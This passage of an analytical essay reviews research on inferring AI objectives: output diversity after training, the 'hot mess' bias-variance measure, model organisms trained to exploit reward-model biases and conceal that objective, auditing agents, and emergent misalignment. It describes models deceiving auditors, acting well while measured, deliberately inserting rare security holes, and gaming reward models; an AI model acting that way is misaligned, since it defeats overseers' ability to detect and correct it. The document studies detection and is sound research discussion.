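|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| First | 1 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| First | 0.1 | almost 1, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Third | 1 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.40 | 1.07 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the output becomes slightly more varied because the reward goes to the answer the original model gave least often. Training on a reward doesn't have to narrow a model's output, but it tends to do so when the reward favours answers that were already common or when the penalty is weak.

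Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's variety. But GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes a loss of variety, whichever algorithm developers use. The formula suggests why, since it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same number. If two correct answers start at 0.5 and 0.05 and earn equal rewards, the first stays ten times as common as the second. Small differences in reward can also have a large effect when *t* is low. An answer worth 1 gains on an answer worth 0.9 by a factor of 1.2 when *t* is 0.5, but by a factor of 7.4 when *t* is 0.05. GX-Chen et al. rescaled the rewards so that training would spread probability over all the high-scoring answers, which made the models' output more varied without making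 it worse.

### A reward is not yet an objective

An observer who knew the old and new probabilities in the example could work backwards to the reward. The first answer became 7.39 times as common relative to each of the others, and *t* times the logarithm of 7.39 is 1. The narrowing is therefore a record of the reward used in training. It does not show that the model now pursues that reward, because the same output could come from a system in which the model has not changed at all.

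Suppose someone adds a filter to the original model instead of training it. The filter always passes the first answer but passes the second and third only 13.5% of the time. Whenever it rejects an answer, the model generates another. The system's answers then have probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, the same as if the model had been trained on the reward. Korbak and colleagues treat training and filtering as two ways of approximating the same target. They compare the process to updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. On this account, the trained model is a revised estimate of what a good answer looks like, and it need not represent or seek the reward.

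MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness would not distinguish the trained model from the original model with the filter. If we take the goal to be giving the first answer, both score 0.65 nats, while the original model without the filter scores 0.06. The answers are equally likely under "the model pursues the reward" and "something selected its answers by the reward", so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many answers an observer collects.

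Some models may still come to pursue their reward, or something that went along with it in training, as the CoinRun agents did when they learned to run to the end of the level. To find out, researchers would need to change the value of the result, as Adams and Dickinson did with the rats. They could tell a model that its usual kind of answer no longer helps the user and see whether it gives a different one. If it didn't, its behaviour would look more like habit, as it did in the rats after 500 presses but not after 100.

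### Raters, teachers and correct answers

In the example, the reward favoured one answer because it was better, but rewards can also favour an answer just because it is familiar. Developers often base rewards on human raters' judgements, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer text that reads the way they expect. They used 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned its wording a higher probability. The weight on familiarity was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference. Familiar wording may also be clearer, so some of the preference could be for quality that the correctness ratings missed.

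If the reward contains such a preference with weight α, the formula raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/*t*. Suppose the three answers from before are equally good. When α equals *t*, the power is 2, and the first answer rises from 50% to 66%. When α is five times *t*, the power is 6, and the first answer rises to 95%. The model would give the same answer nearly every time, although nobody, including the raters, thought it was the best. This may also help explain why different companies' models resemble each other. If their base models learned from similar text, the same answers are probably the most likely ones in each, and each company's raters would push its model towards those answers.

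Rewards may not be the main cause, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety of meaning at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. One version learned to reason at length before it answers, and the other to answers directly. Both went through three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

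| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −62% | −38% |
| Better and worse answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why it lost the most. The direct version started from the reasoning version as it was after the imitation stage, but had more varied teachers and regained some of the lost variety. A third set of models skipped the first two stages, went straight to reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though their training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. They may have kept this much because training stopped well short of the theoretical optimum, or because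 many different texts earned the full reward.

A model that imitates two monotonous teachers will be monotonous whatever its goals, if it has any. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can also be more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data.

Olmo 3's answers lost variety partly because the model improved. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems at a single attempt, and the reasoning version solved 93%. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a set of programming problems, compared with 83.4% on a test of following instructions about format. A narrow range of answers can therefore be a sign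 of competence rather than of a fixed objective.

The models' ideas narrowed, but their vocabulary did not shrink. The reasoning version's stories scored lower than the base model's for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54) but higher for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23). Someone who counted distinct words, as the bot hunters did, would have concluded that training had made the model's output more varied.

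### What happens when someone asks for variety

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple prompt often brings back answers that a model rarely gives after training, so training had not erased them. They asked models for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call Verbalized Sampling. On poems, stories and jokes, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as asking for one answer at a time.

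They also tested successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. The base model scored 45.4% for variety on poems. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after the imitation stage and to 10.8%, less than a quarter of the base model's score, after training on pairs of better and worse answers. With Verbalized Sampling, the same later model still scored around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's score. Its weights were the same under both prompts, so the 10.8% score described its response to one kind of request and not everything it could do.

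Listing probabilities may not be the important part. Human judges rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o gave 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possibilities and Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities, covered 84.3%.

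Schaeffer and colleagues kept to one metaphor at a time but changed the wording of the request. In one version they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and in another they asked it to avoid what most language models would write. Among answers that fitted a single idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Rewording the request seems to make a model repeat its most common idea less often without adding many new ones.

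Karouzos and colleagues made reasoning models answer without reasoning first, and variety did not return. They concluded that developers cannot solve the problem at the prompting stage alone, but their test was narrower than that conclusion because they did not ask the models for more variety.

Narrow output is therefore weak evidence of a fixed goal. A model whose objective was to tell the most typical joke about coffee should keep telling it when someone asks for five jokes. If the model stops as soon as the wording changes, that rules out only fixed goals about the content of the answer. A model with the fixed objective of doing what users ask would also give one stock joke to a person who wanted one joke and five different jokes to a person who wanted variety, and so would a model with a hidden objective unrelated to jokes.

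The wording of a prompt can also matter more than the character a model plays. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models write posts for a simulated social network. Giving the simulated users richer personalities changed the positions they took but not the variety of their vocabulary. Rewording the instruction to act had a larger effect on how much the users differed from each other than switching from a weaker model to a stronger one. An investigator comparing the vocabularies of such accounts might therefore learn more about how the operator phrased the instructions than about what each account was arguing for.

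### What models do without a task

A prompt usually supplies a goal, so one way to look for a model's own goals is to leave the task out. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models this way, three times each. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who gave only brief replies. Each run had ten cycles, and what the model wrote at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next.

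The runs fell into three patterns. In some, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In others, the model ran experiments on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the rest, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

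| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern every time. If the choice of pattern had nothing to do with the model, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the models probably do have characteristic tendencies. Szeider may have exaggerated these tendencies by keeping the randomness of the models' word choice at or near its minimum, which makes repeated runs more alike. Grok 4 was the most varied despite this setting.

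It is less clear that these tendencies are goals. The instructions described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", which already suggests an activity. GPT-5 designed artefacts in one run and built a system for organising knowledge in another, so it kept the same way of working but did not pursue the same result. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and the models' design. No model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, though ten cycles with a notebook and a message box would give little opportunity to pursue a larger aim.

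Anthropic described a more striking case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. When two copies of the model talked to each other with little or no instruction, they nearly always turned to consciousness. Many of the conversations then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual language, and some ended in emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

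The conversations reached a similar end by different routes, which is called plasticity, but this could happen without Claude wanting to talk about these things. A marble in a bowl also shows plasticity. When two copies of one model talk, each copy's message is the other's prompt, and this could produce the same effect without any goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tends to reply 5% more warmly than the message it receives. A person would hardly notice this in a single reply, and a human partner would soon change the subject. Between two copies, nothing pulls the tone back, so after 30 replies it is more than four times as warm as it was at the start. Neither copy needs to aim for the end state or even represent it.

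Habit could explain the direction of the drift. A model that has learned to be agreeable and reflective, and was trained on a lot of writing about artificial minds, might turn to its own nature when it has no other subject. Feedback would then amplify the habit. If the copies were pursuing a goal, they would also return to the theme after an interruption. Anthropic saw the theme in some test conversations where the model had an assigned task, so it can appear without an empty prompt. But these conversations were also long, so drift could still explain it. To distinguish a goal from drift, one would have to change the subject repeatedly and see whether the model returned to the theme.

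Szeider's experiment provides some direct evidence that feedback matters. After the ten cycles, each of the six models continued from the records of all 18 runs as if it had written them, and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok 4's average rating was 1.0 when it continued from its own records and 9.3 when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4's. The model was the same each time, so the difference came from the text it had inherited. GPT-5's ratings changed less, averaging 3.7 after Sonnet's records and no higher than 1.3 after any other model's, which suggests that a model's own habits limit how much a conversation can change its output.

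## Does inconsistent behaviour show that there is no objective?

Inconsistent behaviour counts against an objective only if it is less probable with an objective than without one. This condition applies to people as well as language models. An observer might conclude that someone who buys running shoes on Monday, skips the run on Tuesday and enters a marathon on Wednesday has no settled aim, and people draw the same conclusion about a language model that answers one question five different ways.

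### The hot mess survey

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. He pointed to human beings, who are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet and who change their goals and sabotage themselves all the time. He was responding to the common worry that a very intelligent AI would pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

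To test this, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence (one person both listed and ranked). The coherence raters had to consider how well "a single fixed utility function" explained each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

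In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine-learning models. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but differed widely on the other ranking, so they may not all have meant the same thing by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and he also suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because people understand fewer of the things it does.

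A reader of the essay suggested that people judge a thing's coherence by picturing it in the situations where they expect to find it. More intelligent things turn up in more kinds of situation, so their behaviour looks more varied. Suppose a thermostat encounters two situations and a nurse encounters a thousand, all equally often, and each has a different fixed response to every situation. The effective number of actions is 2 for the thermostat and 1,000 for the nurse, but it is 1 for both once the situation is known.

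Another reader objected that amoebas live everywhere people do, so the difference must lie in how many things a creature can do. Someone who leaves a window open with the heating on looks muddled, but a thermostat in the same room doesn't, because nobody expects it to shut the window. On either explanation, the raters may have been responding to how many things a creature can do rather than to the absence of a goal.

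Under the raters' instructions, having several goals or changing goals also made something less coherent. In Orseau and colleagues' experiment, the triangle that switched balloons looked like a device until the researchers allowed its goal to change. The United States Congress was among the least coherent organisations in the survey. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a reader called Jakub argues that Congress would still pursue intermediate goals effectively if it had the power to get almost anything it wanted. Jakub also quotes Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun study and would rather ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Langosco noted that simple behaviour, such as a ball rolling downhill, is easier to describe as maximising something.

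### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later used a measurement instead of raters. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they asked language models the same question many times, which removes most differences in situation. They measured how much of a model's error came from repeating the same mistake and how much came from variation between attempts.

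Statisticians have long split error in this way:

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average distance between its individual answers and its own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation around that average.

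Take a question with four options, where A is correct. We can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and measure distance by adding up squared differences, which is one of the methods that Hägele and colleagues used. Suppose a model tries the question 30 times and picks A 12 times and each of the others 6 times. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. An attempt that picks A is 0.48 from the average, and an attempt that picks any other letter is 0.88 from it. The variance is therefore 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.72, and error-incoherence is 0.72/1.20, or 0.60. Other patterns of answers (all invented) give these results:

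| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 12 times, C 18 times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 27 times, C 3 times | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The second and third models are wrong equally often, but the one with scattered mistakes scores higher. The last model's mistakes are all the same, but it scores highest because it usually gets the question right.

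Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair;
- questions about how a model would behave, for instance if someone planned to disconnect it, with the safe answer as the target.

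The experiments generally used at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each set. The leading models gave a probability for every option, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a guess. The main results for these questions use a distance measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but squared differences gave similar results.

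On SWE-bench, if a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another attempt.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could no longer measure bias against a target, but the written answers still generally varied more in meaning after longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. A model openly pursuing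 a fixed objective of staying switched on would be unlikely to do that.

The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where variance shrank more slowly than bias as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

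Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of thousands of starting points. The larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance. They infer that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to follow a long path to it reliably.

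Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence on GPQA for every leading model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a larger effect. In a test using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the model in the example that scored 0.60 averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.18 and its error-incoherence to 0.27, but its knowledge and any aims it had would not change. Error-incoherence therefore depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself.

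### Whether difficulty explains the result

Within days, a writer called RobertM criticised the paper at length in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He thought the result on length was fair to report but objected to the emphasis on model size. He argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that for Gemma 3 error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions. He had first made a stronger claim, but softened it after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out results that didn't fit it. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems right.

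The result on length could have gone the other way, because more mistakes don't automatically raise a model's error-incoherence. A commenter on the critique thought the result was trivial, since models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. But if a model's pass rate on one software test falls from 90% to 50%, its error-incoherence on that test also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5. A model that is always wrong in the same way scores 0 however hard the question is. The result therefore had to come from answers that changed between attempts.

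Difficulty could still be the cause, since a model may vary between several answers to a hard question. Hägele and colleagues checked this by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half, so that both halves contained the same questions. Accuracy was nearly the same in each, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided the attempts by number of actions.

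This is good evidence that differences between questions don't explain the whole effect. It doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that is unsure on a particular attempt may reason for longer as a result. Another critic suggested that a short chain of reasoning can make only a few of the options look plausible, while a long one can do so for nearly any option. In that case the pattern would come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it.

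### A stuck dial and a rare fault

RobertM also objected to the word "incoherent". He wrote that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure, and so is a rock. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but said that a rock has no score until someone specifies what it should have done. Johnston thought the example was irrelevant because the paper is about highly capable systems.

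The example does matter for inferring goals, because Hägele and colleagues associate repeated mistakes with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and a stuck dial also repeats its mistakes. RobertM made the same complaint about the bowl experiment, where the smaller networks were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different objective. Mislabelled questions would have a similar effect. Hägele and colleagues assume that their data contains none, so a model that gave the true answer to such a question every time would appear to be consistently wrong.

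The share of a model's error that comes from variance also doesn't show how large the error is. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would come from variance, but it would make hardly any errors. He asked why this should reassure anyone about the model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would differ between copies and from moment to moment.

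That reply holds if the variance comes from changing goals, but variance can have other sources. Suppose an AI programmer leaves the same security hole in one job out of ten, and an automatic test checks for it. Its error-incoherence on that test is 0.9, and over a million jobs it leaves 100,000 identical holes. It might do this by accident, or deliberately because a rare fault is harder to notice. The score doesn't show what the failures have in common, which someone who suspected a hidden objective would want to know.

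### Random moves and good behaviour under test

Variation can also serve a purpose. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time can't be outguessed. An observer who took "rock" as the right answer would give this player an error-incoherence of 0.5, though the player is following a fixed policy for a fixed reason. SWE-bench partly avoids this problem because it scores results. A model can repair a fault with different code every time and still have no error if every version passes the tests.

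Concealment is harder to account for. Sohl-Dickstein argued in his essay that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of an AI's development, whereas a coherent AI with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until its interests and ours diverged. Jakub replied that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes there are no such deceivers. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed because a deceiver would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want, which would count as bias under the measure.

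Deception would count as bias if the test included the outcome the deceptive model was after. On a science exam, a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would have good reason to answer as well as it could. It would then make the same mistakes as an honest model of equal ability, with the same split between bias and variance, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. RobertM made a similar point in the discussion, that such systems look "incoherent" but friendly while someone is measuring them.

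Johnston gave the best argument on the other side. A very capable system with the wrong objective should fail in a consistent direction, because it knows which action serves that objective and has no reason to choose at random. The CoinRun agents failed this way when they ran past the coin. A capable system with the wrong objective is therefore less likely to produce scattered failures than a confused one. The argument covers only systems that act on their objective while someone is watching, and Johnston thought the paper gave only extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI would be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

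Hägele and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave involve pursuing one fixed goal. But the same is true of writing grammatical English, as RobertM points out in a critique, and training has produced models that do it. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said the point was that nearly every property anyone wants in such a system takes work to put there. AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long tasks, so the rarity of goal-directed systems in general is weak evidence about the ones they will build.

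### What the measure can detect

In their summary, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need well-defined targets, which limits what they can measure about hidden objectives. They also believe that training on their tasks rewarded roughly what the trainers intended. Where training rewards something else, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, and conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals.

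How erratic an agent seems depends on the target against which its behaviour is measured. Suppose an agent like the ones in CoinRun always runs to the end of the level and happens to collect the coin in 55% of levels. An observer who treats the levels as repeated attempts at one task, and records only whether the agent got the coin, will calculate an error-incoherence of 0.55 and may decide that the agent is erratic. If the observer instead runs each level many times, the agent will get the coin every time in some levels and never in others, so its error-incoherence will be 0. This shows that the failures are systematic, but an agent that was pursuing the coin and couldn't jump high enough might fail in the same levels. To discover that this agent is heading for the end of the level, the observer has to think of recording where it stops.

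## Do hidden objectives in language models narrow their behaviour?

An observer trying to identify an agent's objective may not think to record the right thing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a language model to have an objective they have chosen. Because they know what to look for, they can check whether the objective narrowed the model's behaviour and whether people who haven't been told the objective can identify it.

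### A model that learned to please a faulty judge

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models sometimes give high scores for bad reasons. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, even where the scores don't match what people want. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both versions went through three stages of training:

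1. The model learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases in reward models, all of them invented. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate, however inappropriate, and numbers with at least one decimal place.
2. It practised on ordinary requests, and the training favoured answers that exploited the biases.
3. It learned not to reveal the objective.

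In sample conversations from the replication, the model explains photosynthesis, gives its efficiency as 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds", and ends by recommending documentaries. In another answer, it denies having a hidden agenda and mentions that July has 31.0 days.

These could be dozens of separate habits rather than one objective. To check, the researchers left five of the biases out of the practice stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. Practice on the others made it exploit these five more often too, as one would expect if it had learned to please reward models in general. A second version, which practised by imitating high-scoring answers, exploited the practised biases more than before but the other five less. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suspect the drop came from a flaw in how they filtered the examples. Whatever the cause, an observer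 who saw only the practised biases would have seen exploitation increase in both versions.

In a further test, the researchers showed the model news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a preference for bullet points. The article attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model whose objective is high scores from reward models should adopt bullet points mainly when the article attributes the preference to a reward model. In the original model, which Marks and colleagues built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. The evidence for a single objective is therefore weaker for the Llama version than for the original.

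Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the original model without telling them its objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can attempt this task only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic also gave it to AI investigators, which it could restart as often as it liked. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When another program pooled the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%.

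The investigators could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which show what a model computes internally. Winning depended on the last two. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigators, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Whether variety of output would have exposed it

The Llama version was trained on general chat requests, so users chose most of its topics. Its biases were also varied, with some concerning recipes or sport, others code style in Kotlin, Swift or Perl, and others word choice in Spanish or Hindi. An observer who counted topics or distinct words would probably have seen a general-purpose assistant with some odd habits. Several of these habits add variety. For example, recommending a film at the end of a chemistry answer introduces a second topic.

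The objective narrowed the results. Whatever the topic, the model tended to produce answers that a reward model with these 52 biases would score highly. An observer could measure this quickly with the list of biases, but would otherwise have to guess what to count.

The model's internal activity also showed some sameness. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active when the model put a country's population in parentheses, added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and it also responded to the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded to ordinary text on chemistry and technology too. The researchers also knew the objective when they picked the feature out, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that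 didn't.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested entropy, lexical diversity or any other measure of variety as a way to detect hidden objectives in language models. Arghal and colleagues found that a model's moves became more varied on harder grids while its goal stayed the same, so a fair test would have to use the same tasks before and after training.

### Training topics that show inside a model

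Under some conditions, a narrow range of topics does reveal a model's training, but the topics appear in its internal activity rather than in what it writes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly finetuned models. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for instance about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, six to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

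The researchers compared each model with the version from before this training. They ran both versions on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the training, recorded the activations halfway through each network, and averaged the differences. Then they read the average difference in two ways:

- They used the model itself to translate the difference into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic.
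- They added an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI investigator, which could also ask both versions of the model up to five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it asked no questions. An investigator that could ask 50 questions but had no internal readings did so for 39%.

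The most surprising case is the cat-loving model, which picked up its preference for cats from training data that consisted entirely of number sequences. Nobody could have found this preference by reading the data, but the internal difference revealed it.

For most of the other models, though, the difference identifies the topic of the training text, which isn't the same as an objective. A model trained on thousands of documents about cake baking need not have the objective of getting anyone to bake a cake. Minder and colleagues think the difference is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better with a constant bias towards cakes. When they removed this bias, predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them.

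The trace also faded when the training was less uniform. The researchers mixed the 40,000 documents on false facts with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the investigators could no longer reliably name even the broad topic. The models mostly still learned the false facts, although one small Llama model learned them less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

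The clear traces may therefore come more from how researchers build test models than from hidden objectives. If a company's model had an unwanted goal, it would probably have acquired it during long and varied training, where the method found the least.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training does not always produce narrow behaviour, so an observer cannot reliably infer the range of a model's training from the range of its behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code after it was trained on a single task, writing computer code with security holes.

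According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment and also saw it in other models, including one from Alibaba.

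A measure of variety would have moved the wrong way here, because extremely monotonous training made the model's behaviour more varied. Suppose an observer sorts the answers to the unrelated questions into acceptable and misaligned. Before training, all of them are acceptable, so the effective number of kinds is 1. After training, 20% are misaligned, and the effective number rises to 1.65.

The reason for the insecure code also matters. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear when users in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code. Someone who looked only at the code from the two kinds of training would find the same security holes, but only one kind spread bad behaviour to other subjects.

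It isn't clear that these models have an objective. The researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in others, though Nature Asia notes that how it spreads remains unclear. A model could have a general tendency to behave badly without trying to bring about any result, and one that gives an acceptable answer four times out of five is not pursuing harm very consistently.

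The effect is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before its narrow training to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers afterwards. They also found that the training shifted activations in a similar direction on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. The internal change was therefore much the same even though the visible behaviour varied, as in the models that leaned towards cakes.

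### How often investigators succeed

*AuditBench* provides the broadest comparison of methods so far. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and received some training not to admit it. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from 6,000 sample conversations, of which 3,000 were ordinary chat.

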